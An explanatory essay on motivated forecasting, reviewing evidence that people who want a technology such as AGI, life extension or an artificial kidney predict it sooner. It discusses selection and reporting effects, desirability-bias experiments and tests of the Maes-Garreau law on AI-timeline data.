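# Motivated forecasting in communities that want a technology to arrive

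## Why people who want a technology may predict it sooner

Motivated forecasting occurs when what people want, gain from or identify with shifts their predictions, whether or not they notice. Forecasts about new technologies raise this suspicion more than most, because the people who know a technology best often hope for it, build it or own a stake in it, and they tend to expect it sooner than everyone else. Critics have accused transhumanists (who hope technology will greatly lengthen and improve human life), Bitcoin holders and AI company staff of motivated forecasting.

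Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, compared public predictions of human-level AI from different groups of people. The median date given by researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, was eighteen years earlier than the median from other AI researchers. The groups were small, but the difference was in the expected direction.

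The AGI researchers' earlier predictions could be wishful thinking. Grace pointed out that they could equally reflect expertise, since these researchers were closest to the work, or a difference in who chooses to work on AGI. The curves of predicted dates would look much the same in each case, so the data could not show which explanation was right. Outsiders should move toward the specialists' predictions if the specialists know more, but should first correct for selection if the predictions are early because people who are already optimistic about AGI choose to work on it.

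### Timelines, medians and calibration

A timeline is a forecast of when a technology will arrive. A useful timeline gives probabilities for different dates instead of a single year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives such forecasts for AI that beats even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the typical expert saw a 25% chance of it by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

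A person's 50% date is their median forecast, meaning they think the event is as likely to come before it as after. A group's median is the middle answer when everyone's answers are put in order. The 2050 above is a median in both senses, since it is the middle expert's 50% date. Two people who both say 2050 may still disagree widely about how likely the event is in the next ten years.

Definitions of AGI differ enough to change forecast dates on their own. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, compares several. One large survey of AI researchers used a definition under which machines do every task better or more cheaply than people, while the forecasting site Metaculus uses a four-part test that includes robotics. The surveyed researchers gave much later dates for automating every occupation than for automating every task, although an occupation is roughly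 a set of tasks. It therefore helps to check that two groups answered the same question before explaining a gap between their forecasts.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. One forecast therefore cannot show whether its author is calibrated. Superforecasters are people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, usually on questions that resolve within a year or so. The organization 80,000 Hours cautions that this skill may not carry over to distant and radically new events.

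### Four explanations for an early date

In a hypothetical example, an association exists to promote an implantable artificial kidney. Its members are dialysis patients, engineers and a few investors, and their median forecast for the first approved device is 2035. Specialists outside the association predict 2050. Four things could produce this fifteen-year gap.

**Desirability bias** is the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it. A patient who wants the kidney may read the report of a good animal trial twice and skim the one about blood clots. She may hold bad news to a stricter standard than good news, or choose the more hopeful estimate when she isn't sure. Krizan and Windschitl (2009), in *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, warn that neither overoptimism nor a link between hope and expectation is enough to prove desirability bias. A patient who doesn't know how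 slowly regulators work will predict too early a date whether or not she wants the kidney. A promising trial can make people both like the project more and expect it sooner. Expectation can also come before desire, as when an investor buys shares because she thinks the device is close, and from then on wants it to arrive.

The engineers differ slightly because they can affect the arrival date. Krizan and Windschitl reserve the term "wishful thinking" for outcomes the forecaster cannot influence, whereas an engineer's optimism partly reflects a plan to work hard. It may also reflect the planning fallacy, the common tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, which Grace lists as a possible explanation for the AGI researchers' optimism.

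**A selection effect** can make a community's predictions earlier even if nobody in it is biased. Suppose ninety young specialists have read the same papers, and their honest guesses spread evenly from 2030 to 2060. The thirty who expect the kidney before 2040 join the association, since few people want to spend a career waiting. Their median is 2035, while the median of the sixty who stay out is 2050, so selection alone produces the whole gap. If the median of all ninety, 2045, is the best available estimate, the members are ten years early and the outsiders five years late. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes the same argument about AI researchers, including the point that the larger group left behind is off by less.

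The economist Van den Steen (2004) showed in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* that people who try to choose the action most likely to succeed will more often choose one whose chances they have overestimated than one whose chances they have underestimated. This applies to choosing a career or an investment.

**A reporting incentive** is a reward, such as money, status or attention, for stating one forecast rather than another. The association's chair might privately expect the technology in 2045 but tell donors 2035. Published predictions can also be skewed early when everyone is honest, because people who expect the technology sooner have more reason to speak. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten authors who write books about the year 2050, each expecting human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it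 before 2050 will mention it, so anyone who later collects predictions from the books will find only the early ones.

**Better information** is the explanation that members of these communities usually favour, and sometimes they are right. For example, engineers may have seen membrane tests that won't be published for two years. In that case, their forecast of 2035 is better than a later one from outsiders who haven't seen the results.

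These explanations can all apply to the same people. 80,000 Hours describes the leaders of AI companies as selected for optimism and rewarded for hype, but also as having the best view of the next generation of systems.

### When doubt looks like disloyalty

Group identity works through desire, selection and reporting, so it is not a fifth explanation. A member who has given ten years to the association wants the kidney, but he also wants the association to have been right, and he would still want that after getting a transplant.

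Identity affects the makeup of the community mostly through who leaves. A member who decides the technology won't arrive until 2055, later than most of the others expect, grows tired of the meetings or stops being asked to speak, and gradually leaves. The median forecast among those who remain becomes earlier, although nobody has adopted an earlier date.

The effect is perhaps easiest to see in what people say. In *Coalitional Instincts*, published by Edge, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby argued that groups built around a factual claim have particular trouble with new evidence, because anyone who questions the claim becomes a bad member and risks losing friends and job offers. He also argued that moderate, sensible statements are poor signs of loyalty, since an honest outsider might make them too. On this view, predicting that a technology will arrive in 2035 shows more loyalty than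 predicting 2045, because outsiders don't predict 2035.

In *Socially adaptive belief*, the philosopher Daniel Williams defends the hypothesis that social rewards and punishments shape what people believe, and not just what they say, through expectations they are unaware of. If he is right, some members sincerely believe the 2035 forecast because the association rewards it, and would give the same date on a secret ballot.

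### Tests that separate the explanations

The four explanations lead to different expectations about what happens to the gap when conditions change.

| Explanation | Forecasts stay private | Money rewards accuracy | Chance decides who joins | Outcomes arrive, over many forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirability bias | Gap stays | Gap stays or partly shrinks | Gap appears | Members too early |
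| Selection effect | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap disappears | Members too early, outsiders somewhat late |
| Reporting incentive | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks | Gap appears only if joining brings the reward | Public forecasts too early, private ones less so |
| Better information | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap disappears if everyone has the same facts | Members closer to the truth |

Privacy is the easiest of these to arrange. If the association's members change their forecast from 2035 to 2045 when they fill in an anonymous form, the chair's speeches were the source of the earlier date. AI Impacts notes that anonymous surveys of AI researchers have this advantage over public statements. Such surveys also reach people who would never have volunteered a view.

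The effect of paying people for accuracy is harder to interpret. Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, consider three explanations for why American Democrats and Republicans disagree about future inflation. If the gap exists only because people lose nothing by being wrong, it should vanish once they are paid for accuracy. If the two sides have read different things, the gap should survive payment, but both should give the same weight to the same new fact. If their reasoning is motivated, they should weigh that fact differently even when they are trying to be accurate. The kidney test therefore needs a second step, in which both groups are paid for accuracy and given the same new trial report, to see whether members revise their forecasts more than outsiders do on good news and less on bad. Even then, a gap that shrinks under payment doesn't prove that people were insincere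 before, since money may also make them think harder. Few people will change an answer today for a prize due in 2050, so in practice the payment has to depend on a nearer milestone.

Random assignment does the most to isolate the effect of desire. Suppose a researcher draws lots in a class of medical students, promises half of them a bonus if regulators approve the kidney by 2035, and gives everyone the same reading. The students didn't choose their group, and neither group has more information. *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) explains why a gap between the groups would then count as bias even if the truth is unknown. An event has only one true probability, so if two groups that differ only by lot give systematically different answers, at least one of them is wrong. The experiment doesn't show which, because the students with the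 bonus might be too early, the ones without it might be too late, or both groups might be too late, with the bonus partly correcting the error.

Experiments that vary how much people want an outcome have given mixed results. Most of them offer small sums of money, which don't reproduce the desire of someone who has been ill for years and needs a kidney, or who has built their life around a movement. Researchers can't randomly assign people to those circumstances.

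When people can't be assigned to a group by lot, timing can help separate selection from motivated reasoning. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, a psychology paper on choice under uncertainty, distinguishes the two by when they appear. If overestimation drives a choice, it is present beforehand, whereas motivated reasoning would be expected to begin afterwards. A researcher could ask young specialists when they expect the technology to arrive, before they apply to the association and again three years later. Selection accounts for the early forecasts of those who said 2035 at the start. Those who moved from 2045 to 2035 after joining have either learned something relevant or picked up the group's bias, and the secret ballot and the shared trial report can help distinguish these explanations.

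Only outcomes can vindicate the members, but a single outcome is weak evidence. If regulators approve the kidney in 2036, the association will feel it has won the argument, but an association of pure wishful thinkers would feel the same. A better test is to score many forecasts, including dates for animal trials, first patients and first approvals, against what happened. Such a record can show whether the members had real information, but it does little to distinguish desire from selection, because both lead members to predict dates that are too early.

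### Pressures toward late dates

People who want a technology sometimes predict it later than they really expect it. A senior surgeon who promised an artificial kidney within five years in the 1990s, and whom journalists still quote, might now say 2050 while privately expecting it in 2040. A whole field can behave like this after a round of hype, because its members remember the consequences of their last promises. Even an outsider with no stake in the device may want to avoid looking foolish.

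Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues made a version of this argument about climate scientists in *Climate change prediction*. They argued that professional norms of restraint and dispassion lead scientists to demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one, and that fear of public attack may add to the effect. They called this "erring on the side of least drama". They were answering critics who said that climate scientists exaggerate to win attention and funding. A writer at RealClimate (2019), a blog on climate science, disagreed. The writer thought the examples showed mainly a preference for numbers over qualitative judgement, and observed that plenty of scientists are happy to make dramatic predictions.

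Hope can also make people predict a later date. Krizan and Windschitl describe people who lower their expectations to brace for disappointment, and others who keep quiet for fear of jinxing the result. A patient who has already been disappointed by two failed devices may want an artificial kidney so much that she says 2050 to guard against being disappointed again. Dread can push predictions later more directly, because people may prefer to think of a frightening technology as far away.

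Fear of a technology can also lead people to predict it sooner, so whether a group wants a technology is a poor guide to which way its forecasts lean. One hypothesis that Krizan and Windschitl discuss is that people mistake their agitation about an outcome for a sign that it is likely, which makes both hoped-for and feared events seem more probable than neutral ones. If so, the owner of a chain of dialysis clinics might expect an artificial kidney sooner because he dreads being ruined by it. Selection and reporting can also favour early dates, because people who think a danger is close are the ones who join groups to fight it, and a danger ten years off gets more attention than the same danger a century off. A community that dreads a technology could have early timelines for these reasons alone, or because it has looked harder at the evidence than anyone else.

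People can have motives for any forecast, so pointing to one proves little. Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) argues that someone can find a bias to explain nearly any view, and that people mostly notice the biases on the other side. The essay also raises a harder problem, which it does not claim to solve. The people with the most at stake are often both more biased and better informed, and listeners focus on the bias or the knowledge depending on whose side they are on. The dialysis patients have an interest, and they have also read every trial report. How far to discount their forecast of 2035 depends on how much more likely they would be to make it if the kidney really were close than if it were not.

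## Experiments on whether wanting an outcome changes the forecast

Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. In surveys of later presidential races, up to the early 1980s, the correlation between the candidate people meant to vote for and the candidate they expected to win ranged from .42 to .68. Krizan and Windschitl's 2007 review, *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, describes many results of this kind but counts none of them as evidence of desirability bias. The same good news about a candidate can raise both hope and expectation, and some voters join the side that already looks likely to win.

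Experimenters avoid this problem by creating the desire themselves. They draw lots, as in the imagined class of medical students, or arrange for the same person to gain from some outcomes and lose from others. Krizan and Windschitl included only experiments that varied desirability in ways like these and gave participants no real control over the outcome.

### Marked cards

Marks ran perhaps the first of these experiments in 1951, with children. She used five pairs of card packs. Both packs in a pair had the same share of picture cards, from 10% in one pair to 90% in another, and she told the children the share. Drawing a picture card won the child a point in one pack of each pair and lost the child a point in the other. Before each draw, she asked whether the child really expected to pick a picture. For the packs with 10% pictures, almost half the children said yes when a picture would win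 a point, and none did when it would lose one. Irwin repeated the experiment with undergraduates in 1953 and found a much smaller gap. Across all the packs, students expected the marked card 61% of the time when it would win them a point and 48% of the time when it would lose them one.

In the early versions, the person asking the question knew which answer the participant was hoping for and might have let it show. Participants also lost nothing by stating a wish instead of an expectation, as the psychologist Julian Rotter complained in 1954. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) fixed both problems in *The desirability bias in predictions*. They used thirty decks of ten cards, and every card in a deck carried one of two marks, such as Z or Y.

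1. A screen that only the participant could see showed what a Z card was worth: a gain of $1, nothing, or a loss of $1. A Y card was always worth nothing.
2. The experimenter, who did not know these values, announced how many of the ten cards were Z. The number ranged from three to seven.
3. The participant clicked on Z or Y as a prediction, and earned 25 cents if it was right.
4. The experimenter shuffled, drew a card and left it face down, so that nobody learned any results until all thirty rounds were over.

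Whether the fifteen students won or lost a dollar depended on the card, whatever they predicted, so their best policy was to ignore the money and predict the more common mark. They predicted Z 68.7% of the time when Z would win them a dollar, 50.0% when it was worth nothing and 38.0% when it would cost them a dollar. The gap was widest for decks with five of each mark. Twelve of the fifteen leaned towards the card they wanted, and none leaned the other way.

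### What the 2007 meta-analysis found

Krizan and Windschitl searched for published and unpublished experiments and found seventeen reports that met their criteria. Their averages depend heavily on the question the experimenters asked.

| Event | Question | Average effect of desire | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of chance | Which outcome will happen? | Odds ratio 2.26 | 841 |
| Game of chance | How likely is the outcome? | g = 0.01 | 286 |
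| Contest or other realistic event | How likely is the outcome? | g = 0.20 | 409 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that desire made no difference. At 2.26, people who predict an unwanted card half the time would predict the same card about 69% of the time if they wanted it. The other measure, g, gives the gap between groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. Wanting a card made people much more likely to predict it but had no visible effect on the probability they gave it. The first average leaves out Marks's children, whose bias was far larger than anyone else's. Asking or paying people to be accurate did not clearly reduce the bias in their predictions. The odds ratio was 2.09 in experiments with such requests or payments and 2.31 in those without, though there were too few experiments to rule out a real difference.

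The average for realistic events comes from only five experiments, and their results conflicted. In two of them, the psychologist Price split participants into arbitrary teams for a dart game. Everyone threw one dart while the others watched. Price then picked one contestant from each team at random, and the remaining players estimated the probability that each contestant's dart would land closer to the bull's-eye. Players rated their own team's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did, even though the teams had existed for only a few minutes.

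Other contests gave weaker evidence that wanting an outcome makes people think it more likely. Klein offered participants $15 if one of two competitors won a contest at estimating numbers of dots. The prize raised their estimate of that competitor's chances only when they had first learned the result of an opening round. In a trivia contest that Krizan and Windschitl ran themselves, students overrated their teammate on easy categories such as fast food chains and underrated the same teammate on hard ones such as baroque music, with no overall bias in either direction. Two further experiments, which were reported in too little detail to include in the average, found no effect. In one of them, some students would get a lottery ticket if the Dow Jones index moved by 20 points, and others would get one if it didn't. The first group thought such a move no more likely than the second group did,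 although a prize for accuracy may have suppressed the bias.

The review found the evidence for desirability bias "surprisingly thin". That was fair in 2007, because nobody had yet run an experiment that assigned people a preference about a realistic event and then asked them just to predict it.

### Guesses and likelihoods

There are three possible explanations for why desire would change what people predict but not how likely they think it is. Desire may change how the evidence looks, so that four Z cards in ten seem like more when Z pays. It may instead lower the probability people require before predicting an outcome, so that a 40% chance is enough to predict a welcome card but not an unwelcome one. In their 2010 paper, Windschitl and colleagues preferred a third explanation, which they called biased guessing, in which people weigh the evidence fairly but guess in the direction they would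 like when the answer feels arbitrary.

To test it, the researchers replaced the cards with trivia questions, such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise. Students won or lost a dollar depending on which answer was true. If desire distorts evidence, it should distort vague memories about whales more easily than an exact count of cards. But the 39 students chose the designated answer 57.9% of the time when they would win money if it was true and 52.3% when they would lose money, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then added nearly unanswerable questions, such as which of two unfamiliar names belonged to the inventor of the lava lamp. The bias returned on these questions, where the corresponding rates were 48.3% and 30.8%.

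In another of their experiments, students marked a position on a sliding scale between the two cards instead of choosing one. Their average answer rose only from 47.8 out of 100 when the card cost a dollar to 52.8 when it paid one. A last group gave both a statistical assessment and a hunch for every deck, and only the hunches leaned towards the card that paid.

Later work supports part of this account. In *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues staged races between toy cars and randomly assigned 53 students to a yellow or a blue team. When the two cars looked equally fast, 75% of the yellow team's predictions were for a yellow win, compared with 43% of the blue team's. When the yellow car looked clearly faster, the figures were 85% and 83%. Biased guessing explains this pattern well. The researchers therefore also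 expected more bias on a track with bumps and posts, because luck makes any prediction more of a guess. But the bias was about as strong on smooth tracks, and adding more obstacles for another 72 students did not change it.

Park, Windschitl and colleagues, in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, found that the wording of a question affected how often people favored the outcome they wanted. In their experiment, 269 students were each assigned a team by coin toss and promised a candy bar if it won, then watched about six minutes of a college basketball game. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball and was one point behind. Among students asked which team would win, 75.4% named their own, compared with 48.9% of those asked which team was more likely to win. Both groups chose between the same two teams, and the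 questions are logically equivalent.

The researchers repeated the comparison with an obstacle race in which one runner, Hobie, led his rival Cody throughout. 82.4% of participants predicted that their assigned runner would win, while 67.6% judged him more likely to win. The whole difference came from people assigned to Cody, 82% of whom predicted that he would win but only 44% of whom favoured him when asked about likelihood. The bias remained when the question was about likelihood, since 67.6% is still well above half, but supporters of the weaker side were much more willing to admit that it was behind.

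The same split occurs among professionals. Park and colleagues mention a study of petroleum exploration in which many industry experts predicted that a well would succeed while putting its chances below 30%. Similarly, a member of the kidney association might announce that the device will arrive by 2035 but, if asked for a probability, say 35%. Anyone who compares that announcement with an outsider's careful probabilities will overstate how much the two people disagree.

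### Football fans over a season

Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, argued that many laboratory studies may have found little effect because card games and candy bars create only weak desires, so they studied people who already cared about the outcome. They invited 902 fans of American professional football to fill in a survey every week of the 2008 season, and analysed the 386 who completed at least 14 of the 17 surveys. Each week the fans predicted the winner and the margin of every game. They earned $3.50 minus 25 cents for each point of average error in their predicted margins, and the best forecaster of the week got a further $50 in gift vouchers. A website showed everyone's earnings.

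The researchers had recruited roughly equal numbers of fans for each of the 32 teams, so unbiased fans would have picked their own team about half the time. The actual fans picked their own team 77% of the time in the first week. The figure fell to 63% in midseason and rose to about 70% by the end. It was as high after four months as after four weeks. The same people's predictions for other teams stayed close to 50%.

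The fans did learn something over the season, as the correlation between their predictions and the results rose more for games involving their own team than for other games. This is compatible with a constant bias, because a fan can get better at telling which games the team is likely to win and still predict too many wins. Massey and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who can tell warm days from cold ones but whose forecasts are ten degrees too high on average.

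The researchers did not assign fans to teams, so the study is open to the objections that Krizan and Windschitl raised against election surveys. To address them, the researchers controlled for the bookmakers' forecast, the actual result, the team's quality, and how much the fan knew about the team and watched it. Fans were 19 percentage points more likely to predict a win for a team if it was their favourite, and 16 points more likely after these controls. Their predictions were also more optimistic for games they said they badly wanted to win. The order of the questions weakens this last finding a little, because fans rated their desire after making their predictions, and forecasting a win may have made them care more about getting it.

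As with the toy cars, the bias was largest when the evidence was most balanced. Fans gave their own team a 70% chance of winning when its actual chance was 50%.

### Dread, stakes and payment for accuracy

A community may also form around a technology it fears. Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, tested the effect of dread in four experiments with 1,116 participants. In the first, sixty people in an Amsterdam laboratory wore electrodes on one wrist. They saw a striped patch on a screen for 150 milliseconds and reported whether it tilted left or right. In some blocks a left tilt brought a one-in-three chance of a painful shock, and in others a right tilt did. Their answers had no effect on the shock, and correct answers could earn money. Participants still identified the tilt correctly less often when it threatened a shock (68.6%) than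 when it was safe (72.3%).

The other three experiments took place online, and participants risked losing money instead of getting a shock. In one of them the gap was much larger, with 77.0% accuracy on safe patterns and 60.3% on threatening ones. Across all four experiments, accuracy was 78.0% on safe patterns and 69.7% on threatening ones, a difference of 8.3 points. Carelessness caused by fear doesn't explain the results well, because participants should then have been most accurate when they had nothing to lose. In the experiment with the largest gap, accuracy on these neutral trials was 71.2%, lower than on safe patterns, where the wrong answer was the threatening one.

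These results count against the idea that agitation makes a feared event seem more likely, at least for threats a few seconds away. On average, people were less likely to identify a pattern correctly when it was the threatening one. But some people consistently leaned towards the threatening answer, and participants with a large gap in accuracy between threatening and other patterns on odd-numbered trials tended to show one on even-numbered trials too. If a movement attracts people of one type, its members could share a bias they had before they joined.

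Engelmann and colleagues also varied the reward for a correct answer, in one case from five pence to ten pounds. In the first three experiments this did not reduce the bias. Participants took longer and reported concentrating more, but they were judging something they had only glimpsed, and extra effort could not improve what they had seen. The fourth experiment gave them up to forty seconds to decide whether most of a hundred dots were blue or red, which is long enough to count. Among the 38% who said they sometimes counted, the larger reward raised accuracy and shrank the bias. This result deserves less confidence than the others because it depends on sorting people afterwards by their own reports. It would explain why paying for accuracy often fails, since payment would help mainly when it leads people to get better evidence rather than think harder about the evidence they have.

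Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, showed 145 Oxford students charts of past prices, described as wheat prices, and asked them to predict the price on a later day. Students assigned to be "Farmers" earned more if the price was high, and "Bakers" earned more if it was low. Everyone also received a bonus for accuracy. Farmers predicted higher prices than Bakers did, even though a cautious Farmer had a reason to predict a low price, since the bonus would then offset some of the lost earnings if the price turned out low. Raising the maximum bonus from £1 to £5 did not narrow the gap.

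The gap between Farmers and Bakers was wider on charts that left students less certain, which again fits the other experiments. But Mayraz also found that the more confident students were more biased, as were those who believed that market prices are predictable. This fits less well with biased guessing, because if the students had thought the task hopeless and simply named a price they liked, the least confident should have been the most biased.

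It is unclear whether a bigger stake in the outcome produces a bigger bias. Mayraz halved the stakes in two sessions and the bias roughly halved, but he had too few students to distinguish this from no change. When Engelmann and colleagues raised the possible loss from ten pence to five pounds, people reported more anxiety and the gap in accuracy grew by 2.7 points, an increase that could be due to chance. The stakes in both experiments were far smaller than an investor's savings or a researcher's career. Rewards for accuracy have been somewhat larger, and Engelmann and colleagues cite one study in which offering up to $50 for accuracy did not correct football fans' expectations of their own team.

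### Forecasts as signs of loyalty

Some of what looks like bias could be a display of support, and people seem to think predictions can serve that purpose. Park and colleagues asked 101 people to imagine a coworker asking about an evenly matched football game. The participants thought "Which team will win?" sounded more like a request for a hunch than "Which team is more likely to win?", although the difference was modest. In a follow-up, participants read about someone who said the evidence favoured one team but forecast a win for the other. They found this more sensible when the forecast was a prediction than when it was a statement about likelihood.

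Listeners who accept such a prediction must suppose that it rests on something other than evidence. An obvious candidate is a wish to support one's side, which Park and colleagues list among the motives that could bias predictions. If listeners take an optimistic prediction as partly a show of support, they can take a pessimistic one as a lack of it. A group could then do what Tooby described and treat someone who says 2050 as a bad member without disputing that person's evidence. Neither experiment measured what participants thought of the forecaster as a group member, so it is an inference that people who read loyalty into forecasts would punish pessimism. Any such effect should be weaker for probabilities, because listeners expect those to follow the evidence.

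Loyalty may also affect how people bet. In some card experiments, participants bet more on the cards they wanted, but Krizan and Windschitl doubted that these bets showed what participants believed. Someone who bets on an unwelcome card either wins the bet but gets the unwelcome card, or avoids the card but loses the bet. People may dislike betting against themselves in this way because they are superstitious or because the bet seems dull.

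Massey and colleagues considered whether the football fans in their study were predicting wins out of loyalty rather than belief, and thought it unlikely. The fans had money at stake. Their optimism extended to teams they merely liked, rose and fell with how much they wanted a particular win, and shrank when the result was nearly certain. The last point is weaker evidence than the others, because a loyal fan has good reason to save optimistic predictions for close games, where they sacrifice little and won't look foolish.

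### Applying the results to distant dates

Of all the laboratory findings, the safest one to apply to technology timelines is that wanting an outcome biases people's judgments more when the evidence is balanced or hard to read. The experiments with cards, toy cars, football, price charts and tilted patches all found this. Forecasts of AGI or an artificial kidney resemble forecasts of a close football game because the evidence about a technology decades away is usually both balanced and hard to read. Specialists who have read the same papers can reasonably defend an arrival date of 2035 or 2050.

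The football study also gives little reason to expect that experience will remove the bias, since the fans received clear results every week for seventeen weeks. Someone who forecasts the year 2050 waits decades for a single result and may have retired or died by then. Krizan and Windschitl argued that people restrain their wishes when they know that events will soon prove them right or wrong, partly to avoid embarrassment or disappointment. They suggested that this might make forecasts less biased than other judgements, such as opinions about one's own talents. This restraint is mostly missing for distant dates, so forecasts about them may be more like those other judgements.

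The experiments could also understate the problem because the experimenters chose the evidence and presented it within an hour or so. A researcher who spends ten years deciding which papers to read and which critics to answer has far more chances to favour welcome news. Students who judge a deck of cards fairly might be less fair about evidence they had collected themselves.

The effect sizes in these experiments do not transfer directly to technology forecasts. The share of fans who back their own team can't be converted into years, and most participants were students or online volunteers with a few dollars at stake. Price's dart players gave probabilities, which allow a rough conversion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the typical expert gave a 25% chance of very capable AI by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. If the probability rises in a straight line between those dates,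 an increase of 3 to 10 points would bring the 50% date forward by one to four years. Grace found a gap of eighteen years between the forecasts of AGI researchers and other AI researchers. Loyalty to a team formed ten minutes earlier is much weaker than attachment to a life's work, so the real effect of desire could be several times larger than in the dart experiments. But these experiments don't justify assuming that desire alone explains an eighteen-year gap.

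The experimenters also made sure that all participants had the same information, so wanting an outcome could only make their forecasts less accurate. Outside the laboratory, people study what they care about. The football fans expected their own team to win far too often, but their own team's results were also the ones they learned to predict better as the season went on. A bookmaker who knew the size of their bias could correct for it and might still learn something from which games the fans expected their team to lose.

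## Transhumanists and predictions that fall within a lifetime

Some transhumanists think their lives are at stake, whereas the football fans who overrated their own teams risked only some pride and a few dollars. These transhumanists hope that medicine will stop or reverse ageing, or that people will be able to copy their minds into computers ("uploading"). Many expect this to follow the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than people make technology advance too fast for anyone to foresee the results. They reason that such machines could quickly work out how to keep people alive.

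Anyone who believes the Singularity will save them from death has a personal stake in exactly when it comes. A sixty-year-old who expects to live to 85 would expect to survive if it comes in 24 years, but to die before it if it comes in 26. If the wish to survive shifts forecasts, the shift should depend on the forecaster's age, which researchers can look up.

### From Maes's chart to Kelly's law

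Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues expected to escape death by uploading their minds, and expected the technology to arrive shortly before they were likely to die. In 1993 she gave a talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, she had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted uploading, and in every case the predicted date matched the year the person would turn seventy.

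Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, retold the story of Maes's talk in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 post on his blog The Technium. Maes had not written up the talk or kept her data, so nobody can check how many people she included or how closely the years matched. Kelly therefore collected predictions of the Singularity himself, along with the predictors' birthdates. He also drew on the journalist Joel Garreau, who had suggested that people tend to expect any technology that seems achievable to arrive within their lifetime. Kelly defined the "Maes-Garreau Point" as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. His Maes-Garreau law holds that most hopeful predictions about technology are for dates no later than this point.

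The name now covers two different claims.

- **The weak version** is the law as Kelly stated it. Most favourable predictions fall at some time before the predictor's expected death.
- **The strong version** is what Maes reported. Predictions cluster just before the predictor's expected death.

For a thirty-year-old who expects to live to eighty, any predicted date in the next fifty years fits the weak version, but only a date nearly fifty years away fits the strong version.

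Kelly's chart barely supports even the weak version. About half of the predictors expected the Singularity before they died, and that figure assumes they would all live to 100. Kelly also suggested that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, so they place whatever they can imagine before it. Someone who dreaded the Singularity would do the same, so the weak version could be true without any desirability bias.

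### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

A better test needs many predictions from people of different ages. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257 made since 1950, including arguments that AI was impossible. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave or implied a date for human-level AI.

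Few of the predictors had stated a probability, so Armstrong reduced each statement to a single year by a set of rules:

1. If the person gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year.
2. If the person gave a range, he used the midpoint.
3. If the source was a survey, he used the median expert's answer.
4. If the person gave a date only for something weaker or stronger than human-level AI, he used that date unchanged, because the database held about as many of one kind as of the other.

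Phrases such as "within thirty years" could mean either a range or an end date, and he read the surrounding text to decide.

Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012), an earlier blog post on the same database, gives the first test of the Maes-Garreau law. Sotala kept only the earliest prediction from each person whose age he could find. He assumed that everyone would live to eighty, or to their current age if they were already older, and calculated the gap between each person's expected death and their predicted date for human-level AI. If the strong version of the law were true, most of the gaps would be close to zero. Only 6 of the 37 predictions (16%) fell within five years of the expected death. The rest ranged from 41 years before it to 184 years after it. In the published paper, which used 55 predictions, 12 (22%) fell within five years.

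A second test used an edited version of the data, described in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, and found a correlation of -0.017, practically zero, between a person's age and the number of years they expected to wait for AI. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they turned eighty, a thirty-year-old would predict a wait of fifty years and a sixty-year-old a wait of twenty, and the correlation would be -1. A few very distant dates might hide a weak relationship in such a small sample, but a match as close as the one Maes reported would be hard to miss.

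The evidence on the weak version is less clear, because the result depends on how long people expect to live. Sotala posted his 37 results, so readers can easily test them against the lifespans that Maes and Kelly assumed.

| Assumed lifespan | AI within five years of expected death | AI at or before expected death |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (Maes) | about 8 of 37 | about 11 of 37 |
| 80 (Sotala) | 6 of 37 | 18 of 37 |
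| 100 (Kelly) | about 3 of 37 | about 27 of 37 |

The figures for 70 and 100 are approximate because some of the predictions were already old. The strong version fails at every lifespan in the table. The weak version fails narrowly at 80 and holds comfortably at 100, and people who believe in life extension may well have expected to live to 100.

The lack of a correlation with age doesn't help settle the matter. If people of all ages said that AI was twenty years away, the correlation would be zero, yet everyone under sixty would be predicting it within their lifetime. Kelly's law also concerns favourable predictions, whereas the database includes people who doubted or feared AI. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner, which would test more directly whether desire affects predictions. It also points out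 that human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from dying, while uploading might. Maes could therefore have been right about the people in her chart.

AI Impacts treats the law's failure as evidence that wishful thinking does not strongly affect AI predictions. That conclusion is too broad, because the strong version of the law describes only one unusual kind of wishful thinker. Someone who wants to survive should be at least as pleased with AI in ten years as with AI in thirty. Hope would make people's predictions cluster at the end of their lives only if they thought AI was difficult and so chose the latest date that would still save them. A forecaster who was simply enthusiastic about AI, or wanted his own research to succeed, would give an early date at any age, and neither test would detect this bias.

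### About twenty years away

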